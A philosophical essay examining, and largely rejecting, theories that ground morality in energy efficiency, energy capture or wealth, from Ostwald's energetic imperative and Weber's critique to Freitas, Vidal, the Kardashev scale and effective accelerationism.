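# Whether resource efficiency and energy acquisition can ground moral value

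## What does it mean to make efficiency or energy use the standard of morality?

In most moral theories, an act is right or wrong because of its effects on people and animals, or because of the duties it keeps or breaks. In a smaller group of theories, the standard is a quantity that a physicist or an economist could measure. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued early in the twentieth century that people should above all avoid wasting energy. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 to speed up technological growth, appeal to thermodynamics to argue for capturing and using more energy. Some lawyers and economists have instead used money as the measure, arguing that resources should go to whoever will pay the most for them.

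These views can lead to different choices in the same situation. Suppose a town owns a gas-fired power station that can supply either a hospital, which would draw 5 megawatts, or a data centre, which would draw 50. The town can also leave the station shut and the gas in the ground. Someone who wants to minimise waste has a reason to leave it shut, since burning gas permanently depletes a store of useful energy. Someone who wants to capture and use as much energy as possible would choose the data centre. Someone who goes by willingness to pay would supply the higher bidder, so the hospital could lose if its patients are poor, even though they need the electricity as badly as well-insured patients would. Most people would choose the hospital without comparing energy use or bids, because patients on ventilators would die without power.

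### What burning a litre of petrol changes

Physicists use the word "energy" more strictly than the phrase "using energy" suggests. Feynman, in *Conservation of Energy*, describes it as a quantity that stays the same through every change in nature, so nobody can use it up. Schulman (2023), in a lecture on thermodynamics, gives the more familiar definition, the capacity to do work, where "work" means pushing something through a distance, as an engine pushes a car. The two descriptions do not quite fit together, because burning a litre of petrol leaves the total energy unchanged but reduces the capacity to do work.

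The litre, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, holds a little over 30 megajoules, or about nine kilowatt-hours. If someone burns it in an open dish, the hot gases mix with the air and eventually warm some 100,000 cubic metres of it by about a quarter of a degree. All the energy is still there, but even a perfect engine running on that quarter of a degree would recover less than a thousandth of the energy as work. Simon Fraser University's *Lecture 11* draws the same contrast between a gallon of petrol and a swimming pool of lukewarm water, because a motorist can use only the petrol, however much energy the pool contains.

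The fire destroyed free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work. (Engineers use a closely related quantity called exergy, which they calculate relative to the temperature and pressure of the surroundings.) Nearly all of the petrol's energy was free before the fire, and almost none was afterwards. When people speak of using or wasting energy, they must mean free energy.

An engine captures some of a fuel's free energy by letting hot gas push a piston, but a good part of the free energy is lost before the piston moves. Dunbar and Lior (1991), in *Understanding Combustion Irreversibility*, calculated what happens when hydrogen or methane burns in a perfectly insulated chamber, where no heat escapes and the total energy stays the same. Burning alone destroyed 23 to 34 per cent of the hydrogen's usable energy and 28 to 40 per cent of the methane's, with larger losses when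 there was more surplus air. The chemical reaction was 94 to 97 per cent efficient. About three-quarters of the loss came afterwards, when the very hot molecules it produced passed heat to cooler ones nearby. Dunbar and Lior did not calculate the loss for petrol, but they report that other researchers had observed similar losses with other hydrocarbon fuels.

Entropy measures this kind of loss. Schrödinger (1944), in *What Is Life?*, takes pains to strip the word of mystery: entropy is as measurable as the length of a rod. To find how much a body gains, one adds heat slowly, divides each small portion by the absolute temperature at which it goes in, and sums the results. The same heat therefore brings more entropy to something cool than to something hot, which is why total entropy rises when heat passes from a flame to the evening air. Energy is conserved and entropy is not. It increases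 in all real processes, as VOER's *College Physics* puts it. Entropy production is the entropy that a process creates. It is proportional to the free energy that the process turns into energy that can no longer do work:

free energy destroyed = *T*₀ × entropy produced

Here *T*₀ is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. If the petrol burns in its dish on a 17 °C (290 kelvin) day, the fire produces roughly 110 kilojoules per kelvin of entropy.

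Power is energy per unit of time. The litre yields about nine kilowatts if it burns over an hour, or about 370 watts over a day.

A living body also runs down free energy, at about 100 watts for an adult, so the litre of petrol holds about as much energy as three or four days of food. An adult's store of energy hardly changes from week to week, but Schrödinger argued that the body still needs food because everything going on in it produces entropy. If the entropy piled up, the body would drift towards equilibrium, the state in which temperatures and concentrations have evened out and nothing further happens, which for an organism is death. An organism avoids this by taking in highly ordered matter and getting rid of entropy, largely by giving off heat.

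Schrödinger called this feeding on "negative entropy". After physicists objected, he conceded in a note to the chapter that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing only for them. He also accepted his colleague F. Simon's point that the argument could not explain why people must eat complicated organic compounds and cannot live on charcoal or powdered diamond. Schrödinger added, for the lay reader, that coal or diamond is also highly ordered when considered together with the oxygen needed to burn it. Order alone therefore does not make something food, because an organism needs free energy in a form that its chemistry can handle. Anyone who wants to stay alive needs a supply of that energy, but, as with water, it does not follow that a larger supply is always better.

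### Three standards

Under the *waste-minimising standard*, an act is right to the extent that it wastes little free energy. The standard comes from Ostwald, who wanted to replace Kant's categorical imperative with "Do not waste your energy" (Čapek 1967, *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*). Applying it requires a distinction between waste and use that cannot be drawn from physics alone, since a surgeon's lamp destroys free energy just as a lamp in an empty corridor does. Counting all destruction of free energy as waste would imply that a town should shut down its power station, while counting only pointless destruction requires someone to decide which purposes have a point. Efficiency depends on a similar judgment, because it is wanted output divided by input and cannot be calculated until someone specifies the wanted output.

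On the *energy-maximising standard*, an act is right to the extent that it increases the energy captured and used. Effective accelerationism is the best-known recent view related to it. An act can meet this standard but violate Ostwald's, as the data centre may.

*Wealth maximisation* holds that an act or rule is right if it maximises total value, measured by what people are willing and able to pay. Although it involves no physics, it belongs with the other two because it also judges right and wrong by a measured quantity of resources rather than by good lives or duties, and because economists call arrangements that do well on such tests "efficient". Since the measure depends on ability to pay, a patient with no money adds nothing to the total, however much they want to stay on a ventilator.

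### Proxy, criterion and ground

A person who says that energy use matters morally may be making any of three claims, and they need very different support.

The most modest claim is that energy use is a *proxy* for what is good. The two tend to rise and fall together, so a government can watch one to learn about the other. This can be settled with statistics, and to some extent it has been. Frigo and Hillerbrand, in *Energy Ethics, Justice and SDG7*, note that studies since the 1970s have confirmed an important correlation between energy use per head and human well-being, at least up to certain thresholds. They add that "energy in itself is not what people value". People want light, warm rooms and cooked food, and energy use is a rough guide to whether they have them. Frigo and Hillerbrand also report that in 2018 some three billion people still cooked with unhealthy, polluting fuels. A smoky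 fire may well burn more fuel per meal than a clean stove, in which case ranking households by energy use would place the one with the smoky fire higher.

A bolder claim is that energy use is the *criterion* of right action, the test that separates right acts from wrong ones. Unlike a proxy, a criterion cannot have exceptions, so one clear case of a wrong act that passes the test is enough to refute the claim, or at least to require revising it.

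The boldest claim is that energy use is the *ground* of value, meaning that it is what makes things good or acts right. A criterion could have no exceptions and still not be a ground, so even a perfect correlation between energy use and right action would leave the question open. If every extra joule used brought somebody a little more happiness, "use more energy" would always pick out the right act. A philosopher who thought happiness was the only good would accept that rule but deny that energy use was what made the acts right.

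A body temperature of 37 °C is a fair sign of health, and a nurse is right to check it, but health does not consist in having that temperature. A drug can bring a fever down while the infection continues, and a person with a broken leg may have a normal temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a similar example of a medical test whose result indicates that the patient is well. The result is good in the sense that it is good news, but it does not make the patient any healthier.

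Money is more closely linked to how well people live than a thermometer reading is, because it buys medicine as well as indicating who can afford it. Still, if a government doubled every bank balance, wage, debt and price overnight, nobody would live any better. Energy is more like money than like the thermometer reading, because electricity helps keep the patient alive. This probably explains some of the appeal of the energy standards, since people can easily mistake something that helps produce so many goods for what makes them good.

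### Where the chain of reasons stops

Philosophers distinguish between instrumental and final value. A thing has *instrumental value* if it is valuable because it helps bring about something else. It has *final value* if it is valuable as an end, for its own sake, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) define the term in *A Distinction in Value*. Many sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia, call this "intrinsic value."

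One way to find final value is to keep asking why something is worth doing. We run a power station to supply a hospital, and we supply the hospital so that its ventilators work and its patients live. Asked why it is good that the patients live, some people will say that it just is, and others will mention the pleasures or friendships still ahead of them and stop there. Hardly anyone would say that those friendships are good because they use energy. For an energy theory of value to be true, the chain of reasons must end in energy, or energy must be what makes the last thing in the chain good.

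Many philosophers think that whatever has value has it because of features that are not themselves evaluative. On one such account, pleasure is good because of how it feels. The second option likewise says that something is good because it uses free energy, so we can't reject it merely for explaining value by something that is not a value. It has few supporters, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces William Frankena's long list of things that are supposedly good for their own sake, including life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, love, adventure and good reputation. According to the entry, almost any philosopher who has addressed the question will find an answer on the list. Energy and efficiency are not on it, but that proves little by itself, because the entry also notes that the list has no explicit place for wild nature, which more and more people now think is valuable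 for its own sake.

To test whether a thing is good for its own sake, G. E. Moore suggested imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. Suppose a lifeless planet were covered in solar panels, each powering a heater, with nobody there or anywhere else to feel the warmth. The planet would capture and use a great deal of energy. If that seems worthless, then energy use is probably not good for its own sake, and in ordinary cases we care about what the energy does for someone. This argument relies on a judgment about the case, and a convinced energy-maximiser may judge it differently.

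A useful thing can also have final value. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggested that a beautifully enamelled frying pan may be good for its own sake partly because of the role it plays in our lives. So pointing out that energy is useful does not show that it lacks final value. But on her account the pan's value depends on people who cook with it and care for it, so the example gives little support to a theory that makes energy the basis of all other value. Some philosophers doubt that anything has final value. Monroe Beardsley argued that each valuable thing is good only for the sake of something further. If he was right, energy has no final value either.

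If energy use is good only because of what it achieves, getting the same result with less energy loses nothing of value. An engineer who finds a way to run the hospital on half the gas has then done something good without qualification. For someone who values energy use for its own sake, the same improvement is a loss, at least until somebody finds another use for the saved gas.

### What a successful theory would have to do

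A moral standard based on efficiency or energy use would first have to specify what to maximise or minimise. "Maximise energy" does not work because the total amount of energy never changes. "Maximise the free energy captured and used" is better, but it does not specify whether to maximise the total or the rate, and these can differ because a town that burns its gas at full power this year has none left for the next. The instruction also leaves open whose use counts and over what period. Minimising waste requires a definition of waste, and maximising wealth requires specifying whose money counts and how they acquired it.

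A theory that makes efficiency or energy use the standard of morality has to give a reason to pursue it. The facts that organisms need free energy and that entropy rises describe how the world is. Hume observed that premises purely about what is the case do not yield a conclusion about what ought to be, so a theory that starts from physics has to justify the step from one to the other or show that it doesn't need that step.

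The standard's verdicts must also be defensible. They need not match common opinion, which has often been wrong, and defenders of happiness as the only good have also had to accept some strange conclusions. But an unwelcome verdict needs a reason strong enough to justify it. If the standard requires a town to send its electricity to a data centre while the hospital goes dark, and the only reason given is that 50 megawatts is more than 5, the patients' families can reasonably ask why the larger number matters.

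## Why did Ostwald and his successors hold that wasting energy is wrong?

Wilhelm Ostwald (1853–1932) helped found physical chemistry and won the Nobel Prize in 1909. He also championed *energetics*, the doctrine that energy is the only reality and that matter is a bundle of energies. Kim (2006), in *Wilhelm Ostwald (1853-1932)*, describes how mathematicians, physicists and chemists united against the doctrine at a congress in 1895 and ended it as a scientific programme. Ostwald then applied it to social questions. He gave up his Leipzig chair in 1906, retired to a country house that he named "Energie", and argued that people could reform language, labour, law and politics by asking how to waste less energy.

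### From the second law to a moral rule

Ostwald's argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics, by which every real process permanently destroys some free energy. He compared this loss to the sin against the Holy Ghost, which Christians traditionally regard as the one unforgivable sin. He first meant the comparison half as a joke, but later came to see irreversible loss as the reason choices matter. *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)* attributes to him the view that the concept of value would be meaningless if time could run backwards. A careless driver could then undo a crash. Because time does not run backwards, someone who burns a litre of petrol in an open dish loses every other use of it.

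The sociologist Max Weber summarised Ostwald's view of how people use free energy in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1909, English translation 1984), a hostile review of the book in which Ostwald applied energetics to culture. Nearly everything that happens on Earth runs on free energy from the sun. Culture, according to Ostwald, consists in bringing more of that energy under human control and losing less of it on the way to human purposes. He measured progress in reducing these losses by dividing a process's useful energy output by its raw energy input. A petroleum lamp was 2 per cent efficient and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle 10 per cent, so a household that switched from the first to the second could get the same light from a fifth of the energy. Ostwald regarded coal as an inheritance that people were squandering, and he thought that a lasting economy would have to run on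 each year's sunlight.

Every purpose needs free energy, and lost free energy never comes back. Waste therefore leaves people permanently less able to do whatever they want. By about 1910 Ostwald had condensed this argument into what he called the energetic imperative: "Waste no energy, use it!"

Ostwald thought his rule against wasting energy superior to Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. He argued that Kant's rule covers only how people treat one another, while his own covers everything a person does. He also claimed to derive Kant's rule from his, on the grounds that fairness saves energy because unfair treatment provokes resistance, which dissipates energy. But this argument holds only when the victims can resist. A guardian who cheats an orphan out of money she never knew about meets no resistance, and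 a tyrant whose subjects are too frightened to resist may waste very little energy.

The appeal to irreversibility is also incomplete. A toothache would hurt while it lasted even if a dentist could later undo it and erase the memory of it, so some things would matter even in a reversible world. And good uses of energy, such as lighting a surgeon's lamp, are as irreversible as bad ones.

Ostwald accepted some loss of energy, because a conversion without any loss would take infinitely long. Working faster uses more free energy, so he concluded that each task has a best pace, beyond which the time saved is worth less than the extra energy used. The conclusion is sensible, since an ambulance should travel faster than a hay cart. But finding the best pace requires knowing how much the time saved is worth, and that depends on who is waiting and what for.

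### Law, war and punishment

While Ostwald was at Leipzig, a man secretly tapped someone else's electricity supply to run a lamp. The judge refused to call it theft, because the law defined theft as taking a movable thing. Ostwald replied that the man had taken energy, a product that power stations make from coal and sell. The lawyers thought little of his argument, though legislators later made the act punishable. Weber sided with the lawyers. He argued that whether an act counts as theft depends on how the law defines theft, and that courts have good reason to let legislators decide when to extend criminal law. Ostwald was right about what the man took, but physics could not settle how far a judge may extend a statute.

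Ostwald valued legal order because it saves energy. People who are fighting do no useful work, so a court that ends a quarrel saves energy, much as a household does by replacing its petroleum lamp. By the same reasoning, he considered war an enormous waste. Before 1914 he campaigned with the peace movement, urged France to disarm on its own, and predicted that aircraft would make borders impossible to police, which he welcomed because he thought borders wasted energy too.

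Once war came, Ostwald defended German nationalism by arguing that the German state, with its organisation and minimal waste, was the highest form of society yet to evolve. He had not changed his standard. Fighting wastes energy, but so does disorder, and anyone convinced that the victors will organise a continent more efficiently can expect the war to save more energy than it wastes. The imperative does not specify whose losses to count or how far ahead to look, so a pacifist and a nationalist could both appeal to it.

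Ostwald wanted punishment to preserve the offender's capacity for work. Weber reports that he also recommended castration for people with a "murder instinct" and milder prison sentences for the socially prominent, because they suffer more from prison. Weber pointed out that the proposal for milder sentences rests on an idea of proportionate retribution and has nothing to do with energy.

Weber then worked out what a penal code based only on energy would require. Building prison walls, catching offenders and feeding guards all take energy, while a hanging takes very little. By this reasoning, the state should hang pensioners, historians and philologists, who improve nobody's efficiency, but only flog chemists. If Ostwald rejected these conclusions, he had to admit relying on something other than energy.

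### A formula for happiness

Ostwald also proposed a formula for happiness:

*G* = *E*² − *W*²

*G* stands for happiness (*Glück*), *E* for the energy a person spends willingly and *W* for the energy they spend against their will. Here are three imaginary people, with a plain subtraction alongside for comparison:

| | *E* | *W* | *E*² − *W*² | *E* − *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard, mostly gladly | 10 | 2 | 96 | 8 |
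| Works hard, nearly half of it resentfully | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Does little, all of it gladly | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

By plain subtraction, the person who does a little gladly is happier than the resentful hard worker, but the squares in Ostwald's formula reverse the ranking and make that person less than half as happy. Because *E*² − *W*² equals (*E* − *W*) × (*E* + *W*), the formula multiplies the surplus of willing over unwilling effort by total effort, so it favours a strenuous life. If the resentful worker's willing and unwilling efforts both doubled, to 20 and 18, the score would rise from 19 to 76.

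Strenuous people may be happier, but showing this would require studying them. The formula for kinetic energy squares the speed because stopping a car going twice as fast takes four times the work. Nothing comparable supports the squares in the happiness formula.

The units are also a problem, because if *E* and *W* are in joules, happiness comes out in joules squared, a unit with no known meaning. The total also depends on how one divides the day. If the first person's day is split into two equal halves, each with 5 units of willing effort and 1 of unwilling effort, each half scores 24 and the two add up to 48, although the whole day scores 96. Reading *E* and *W* as rates of energy use avoids this second problem, but the formula still needs a constant to convert its result into happiness, and nobody can find that constant without first measuring happiness some other way.

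The formula also depends on a distinction between willing and unwilling effort, which physical measurements cannot establish. A calorimeter may record the same heat from a hiker and from a prisoner on a forced march. Under the formula, the hiker is happy and the prisoner is miserable because only the hiker wants to be walking. The formula is therefore a theory about doing what one wants, with energy as a rough measure of how much one does. It also fits poorly with the imperative not to waste energy, since a person who happily dances all night scores well however little the dancing achieves.

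Weber made a related complaint about Ernest Solvay, the Belgian industrialist who encouraged Ostwald's social theories and to whom Ostwald dedicated his book. Solvay multiplied each person's usable energy by a coefficient for their usefulness to society. Weber objected that each coefficient was a personal value judgment disguised as mathematics, and wrote that he and Solvay must have "totally different coefficients". He did not object that nobody could measure them, since economists also use idealised quantities.

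### Weber's case against the theory

Though critical of energetics, Weber agreed that students of society should take account of the physical and chemical balance sheets of economic development. He also thought that economists could make their terms for production clearer by learning from physics and chemistry. He credited Ostwald with admitting that his own account might cover only one side of culture.

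Weber's main charge was that Ostwald had turned the "world-picture" of one science into a "world-view". A chemist may describe how energy moves through a factory or a city, but Ostwald also recommended policies on schools, crime and prices as though they followed from that description. According to Weber, he had drawn them from quite different principles. Weber accused him of "naturalism", which he defined as the attempt to derive value judgments from scientific facts.

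Ostwald treated the species as a single being when he remarked that the general problem of living things is to secure the longest possible life. Weber asked why he should care about the species. An individual who would rather burn coal now is not mistaken about energy, and no ratio of useful to raw energy creates a duty to people not yet born. Many of us think there is such a duty, but our reason is that those people will need warmth and food.

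Ostwald's vocabulary may have made the slip easier to miss. His word for the ratio was *Güteverhältnis*, and *Güte* can mean moral goodness as well as quality. In his *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture*, Mikkelsen (1984) accuses him of turning description into praise by sleight of hand, and so translates the word as "goodness proportion". This is a little harsh, since Mikkelsen himself notes that a closely related German term is a plain synonym for efficiency. The English phrase probably makes the trick look cruder than it did in German.

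Weber also denied that progress always saves energy. He argued that a fair comparison between a hand loom and a power loom would have to count all the solar energy stored in the coal the power loom used, and that there is no reason to suppose the power loom would use less energy. Manufacturers adopted it because it lowered their costs, which do not rise and fall with energy use. Similarly, he thought that a device for turning sunlight directly into electricity might convert energy far less efficiently than a coal-fired steam engine and still beat it in the market. He was wrong to claim that no engine would ever match the efficiency of human muscle, since modern gas-fired power stations are much more efficient. But his objection needs only one example of progress that uses more energy than what it replaced.

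These examples count more against Ostwald's account of history than against his ethics. A committed follower could accept that the power loom wasted energy and conclude that the manufacturers were wrong to install it. Weber's examples from art are harder to answer in this way. A beautifully made table takes a great deal of energy to produce, but burning it gives no more heat than burning a lump of wood the same size. If the best work were the one with the best ratio of result to energy, the fastest painter would be the best, and progress in art would consist of making paint with less energy.

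Knowledge raises the same difficulty. Nothing suggests that true thoughts take less energy than false ones. Identifying truth with usefulness does not solve the problem, because some truths save nobody any energy. Weber thought that freedom of conviction raised a similar problem. People who argue about religion or politics use energy that they might have put into production, so a consistent opponent of waste would have to discourage them. He warned that in practice this would teach people to submit to whatever social order they lived under.

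### What Ostwald could have replied

Ostwald complained that his critics among the sociologists could not follow his arguments, but he had a better answer in his own slogan. Its second half is an instruction to *use* energy, and he consistently had human purposes in mind. A cabinetmaker who spends a month on a table that gives pleasure for a century wastes nothing, because making such a table is a use of energy. Weber's hangings and speed-painting contests follow from a rule to spend as little energy as possible, whereas Ostwald's rule was to lose as little as possible in achieving whatever people wanted.

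On this reading, the imperative is good advice for almost everyone. A hospital, a monastery and an opera house have very different aims, but each can do more to achieve them if its boiler leaks less heat. Ostwald could add that energy deserves special attention because, unlike money, nobody can create more of it.

The reply succeeds by giving up the most ambitious part of the theory. What counts as waste now depends on human purposes, which we can't derive from the imperative. A town could use it to justify fixing its boilers, but not to decide whether to build the hospital or the opera house. The advice also applies to resources other than energy. Weber observed that people scatter iron, copper and zinc beyond recovery, and he thought this could exhaust supplies in little more than a thousand years if the pace kept increasing. Metals, time and attention all serve many purposes, and we do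 not usually treat thrift with any of them as the whole of morality.

Ostwald's reputation among sociologists has nevertheless improved. Stewart (2014), in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, argues that the discipline neglected him mainly because of Weber's review. She translates a chapter he published in 1908 and credits him with seeing how much energy and its transformations matter to culture. She also argues that the way Weber and his fellow sociologists Georg Simmel and Ferdinand Tönnies engaged with Ostwald shows how useful his work could be for thinking about technology. Weber's concessions partly support her. But one can accept all of this and still reject the energetic imperative, since a society's dependence on coal may explain a great deal about it without showing how it ought to live.

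### From saving energy to creating order

In 1959 the American physicist R. B. Lindsay proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" that everyone should fight as hard as possible to increase the order around them, against nature's tendency towards disorder. He restated it in a 1970 conference paper, *The Larger Cybernetics*.

Lindsay described life as a local "consumption" of entropy. He compared it to a refrigerator, which moves heat from a cold place to a warm one while the power that runs it produces more entropy elsewhere. Civilisation continues the same struggle on a larger scale. The second law means that we must lose in the end, when the universe runs out of usable energy, but Lindsay felt that "the challenge to fight on is still there". This suggested to him that each of us should consume as much entropy as possible, a rule he thought "possibly not unworthy" to stand beside Kant's imperative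 or the Golden Rule.

His wording is rightly modest. Some people respond to a hopeless struggle by fighting on and others by enjoying the time they have, and physics gives no reason to prefer either response. The refrigerator example also gives him little support, because a refrigerator running empty in an abandoned house consumes entropy just as well as one that keeps a diabetic's insulin cold.

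Lindsay had also changed the subject from free energy to order, a word that covers very different things. He conceded that order was hard to define, but still applied his imperative to social unrest and to attacks on rational thinking in education. Thermodynamics has almost no bearing on either. According to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose account Lindsay cites, a system's entropy depends on the number of ways its parts could be arranged. Putting a thousand shuffled books into alphabetical order therefore lowers their entropy by at most 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin. A librarian who spends an hour on the job gives off heat at about 100 watts, which adds roughly 1,200 joules per kelvin of entropy to the surroundings, more than 10²² times as much. An orderly library is valuable only because readers can find the books.

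In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) took the idea further. He wanted rules for meetings between humans and extraterrestrials, and thought Kant's were inadequate because Kant had not considered beings whose minds might be as far above ours as ours are above a termite's. Freitas based his "thermoethics" on entropy alone. Its first principle is that all living beings should minimise the total entropy of the universe or, as he also put it, maximise its total "negentropy", meaning roughly order or information. He described this as life's mission to build as much complexity as possible into the available matter and energy.

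Taken literally, the principle makes the librarian's work wrong, because lifting the books creates far more entropy than putting them in order removes. Freitas clearly did not intend this, but his wordings of the principle imply different goals. A crystal cooled almost to absolute zero has very little entropy and little complexity, while a rainforest has a great deal of both. Someone who wanted to carry out life's mission would therefore have to know whether to aim for low entropy or high complexity.

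Freitas derived three duties from the first principle, which were, in order of priority, to avoid destroying, to preserve and to create. These duties are humane, but he added that "the more negentropic an entity, the greater are its rights". Under his Rule of Submission, a less ordered species should willingly accept what a more ordered one does to it, as long as the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. He allowed a right of self-defence only when defence creates less entropy than it prevents.

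Suppose that visitors with vast memories wanted to take apart a human city to study it, promised to store more information than they destroyed, and had no gentler way to obtain it. If they would in fact store more than they destroyed, the inhabitants would have a duty to cooperate. Freitas might reply that the duty not to destroy ranks higher, but he judged destruction by its effect on the order of the whole universe, so an act that reduces order in one place can still be right. The inhabitants could object that they want to live, but under thermoethics this objection matters only as a question about how much information they contain.

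### Vidal and the wasted starlight

The philosopher Clément Vidal traced this line of thought back to Ostwald. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal (2013) looks for values that could apply to any intelligent being, anywhere, over billions of years. He turns to thermodynamics because every such being, whatever its chemistry, needs energy. He uses Ostwald's rule against wasting free energy to condemn killing and the burning of libraries, since both destroy organisation that took a long time to build.

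Vidal then applies it to the sun, using figures that the space scientist David Criswell published in 1985. People in industrial countries were using about 20 kilowatts each, which their critics called wasteful. The sun was sending 81 million gigawatts into deep space for every person on Earth, about four trillion times as much. Vidal calls this an example of humanity's failure to be thermoethical. He argues that it would be right to travel to the stars and do "intelligent work" with their energy instead of letting it dissipate, though we should start by making the most of the sun.

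Vidal turns a rule of thrift into a duty to capture energy by counting unused starlight as waste. Coal remains available if we leave it in the ground, so a town can waste less of it by burning less. Starlight is lost if nobody captures it. If a star gives off a fixed amount of energy, *S*, and people use an amount *U*, the waste is *S* − *U*. Nobody can easily reduce *S*, so the only way to waste less is to use more, and a civilisation that leaves its sun alone breaks the rule against waste.

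Before Vidal, Ostwald had already described uncontrolled losses in nature as squandering and listed a larger supply of raw energy among the aims of culture. Once natural losses count as waste, minimising waste begins to require the same things as maximising energy.

Natural losses probably shouldn't count, though. A dripping tap in a village short of water leaves somebody thirsty, but sunlight passing into empty space may leave nobody worse off. People who could have done something worthwhile with the energy do have a reason to regret losing it, but that reason comes from what they could have done. Vidal implicitly acknowledges this with the phrase "intelligent work".

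He is less careful when he compares hypothetical civilisations that feed on stars. Those living around black holes would be "very thermoethical", because they would use up all the matter in the surrounding disc, while those around white dwarfs would take in only a tenth of theirs. He ranks whole civilisations by the share of matter they consume, without considering whether anyone in them is free or happy.

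Vidal finds thermodynamic values insufficient and thinks they may be too simple. A revolution causes chaos and bloodshed but may lead to a fairer society, and the catastrophe that disrupted the Earth's ecosystems about 65 million years ago allowed mammals to flourish. A defender can say that such upheavals are justified if they lead to better organisation or a better use of energy in the long run. Vidal replies that people in the middle of a crisis can't know whether it will lead to something better or to ruin. The rule is so general that it is hard to apply in practice.

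Elsewhere, Vidal denies that information is objective, because a message informs only someone whose uncertainty it reduces and whose goals it serves. But he also quotes with approval Freitas's principle that a being should have rights according to how much information it contains. If Vidal is right about information, nobody can work out those rights without first deciding whose goals matter.

He therefore supplements the thermodynamic values with others taken from evolution, such as a balance between competition and cooperation. These are also insufficient, because they can guide adaptation to any circumstances for any purpose. To supply a direction, he adds what he calls developmental values, including the growth of rationality and the decline of violence. He considers the endless continuation of evolution the ultimate good. On this view, starlight matters because evolution needs energy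 to continue, so capturing it is again a means to something else. Endless evolution may not be good, however, since evolution so far has involved a great deal of starvation and disease.

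## Does the physics of life show that using more energy is better?

Vidal ranked imaginary civilisations by how much of the matter around them they consumed. The American anthropologist Leslie White had already ranked real societies in a similar way. In 1959 he summed up cultural development in the formula *E* × *T* = *P*, where *E* is the energy a society harnesses, *T* the technology it uses to do so, and *P* the goods and services it produces. White held that culture advances when people harness more energy per head each year, control it more efficiently, or both. He distinguished five stages, in which people drew successively on their own muscles, domesticated animals, crops, fossil fuels and nuclear energy.

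White was trying to explain why societies change, and moving from firewood to coal does change them a great deal. But he also called cultures "high" or "low" according to how much energy they harnessed per head. If "high" only means using a lot of energy, his law is partly true by definition. If it means wiser or happier, his formula doesn't support the ranking. White's two measures can also give different results. If a society halves its energy use and doubles the efficiency of its technology, it produces as much as before, so its rank stays the same by the formula but falls by energy per head. The anthropologist Margaret Mead argued in the same decade that technologically advanced cultures often had things to learn from less advanced ones, which is hard to show on a single scale.

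The best-known ranking by energy comes from astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was considering how to detect radio signals from other civilisations. The power a civilisation commands limits how strong a signal it can send, and so how far away anyone can hear it. Kardashev therefore sorted civilisations into three types, with roughly the power of a planet, a star and a galaxy at their disposal. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

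*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

Here *P* is power in watts. Type I is 10¹⁶ watts, Type II is 10²⁶ and Type III is 10³⁶. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is 13.3, so *K* is about 0.73. Each tenfold increase in power adds only 0.1 to *K*, and reaching Type I would take about 500 times as much power as we use now.

The Kardashev scale classifies civilisations by how much power they use. It was meant to help decide what signals to listen for, though people often talk as if moving up it were progress. Astronomers also classify stars by brightness, without treating brighter stars as better. A planet whose armies exploded a one-megaton bomb every second would release energy at about 4 × 10¹⁵ watts and score 0.96 for as long as the war lasted. Sagan thought power was incomplete even as a description of a civilisation, and he added a separate letter for the amount of information it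 holds.

### From free energy to "utility"

Effective accelerationists do offer a reason to climb. Their fullest statement of it is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which appeared in 2022 in the newsletter of Beff Jezos, an online alias of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Physics.* Life arose through dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its environment and so preserve and copy itself.
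2. *Physics.* The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy.
3. *Physics, extended to biology and economics.* Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all forms of this process.
4. *Forecast.* Societies that leave the process alone will become larger, more intelligent and better at finding free energy, and in the long run will outperform societies under central control. Conscious minds will also win out over unconscious ones.
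5. *Value.* People should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

The most familiar argument in the *Notes* is against central control. Regulators have incomplete information and rely on simple models of a complicated society, so a society that suppresses experiment will adapt badly. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in 1945 without using thermodynamics, and it would be no weaker if dissipative adaptation turned out to be false. The *Notes* also appeal to Fisher's theorem in genetics, that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. But fitness here means success in leaving offspring, which tapeworms also have, so higher fitness doesn't show that a population is morally better.

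The argument depends heavily on the word "utility", which has no meaning in thermodynamics. In economics it usually means how well an outcome satisfies somebody's preferences. In the statement of the physics, matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". When the argument turns to capitalism, the thing to capture is "any sort of utility/energy". In the final statement of the movement's aim, civilisations extract free energy and go on "converting it to utility". "Utility" has replaced "entropy", although people want utility and usually regard entropy as waste. The physics might support a claim about how much entropy the future will contain, but not a claim that the result will satisfy anyone's preferences.

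Other statements of the view go further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a critical discussion, lists among the movement's main arguments that intelligence and energy use should increase each other until both go to infinity.

Tyler, in *God's Utility Function*, reaches a related conclusion from biology. In 1995, Richard Dawkins asked what a divine engineer would have been trying to maximise in designing living things, and answered "DNA survival". Tyler answers entropy production. He traces the idea to Alfred Lotka, although Lotka's 1922 proposal was about the rate at which living things capture usable energy, now known as the maximum power principle. Tyler argues that entropy production explains roughly the same facts as DNA survival and many more, since it also covers flames and other lifeless systems.

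Entropy production seems to explain fewer of the facts that biologists care about than DNA survival does. A bird feeds its own chicks and ignores the neighbour's, which DNA survival explains, but the neighbour's chicks would produce just as much entropy from the same worms. Tyler also claims that life makes Earth better than the Moon at degrading sunlight into heat, but the Moon absorbs nearly nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches it, compared with Earth's seven-tenths. Earth does give off its heat at lower temperatures, which produces more entropy per joule, but a lifeless planet with air, oceans and a short day would do much the same.

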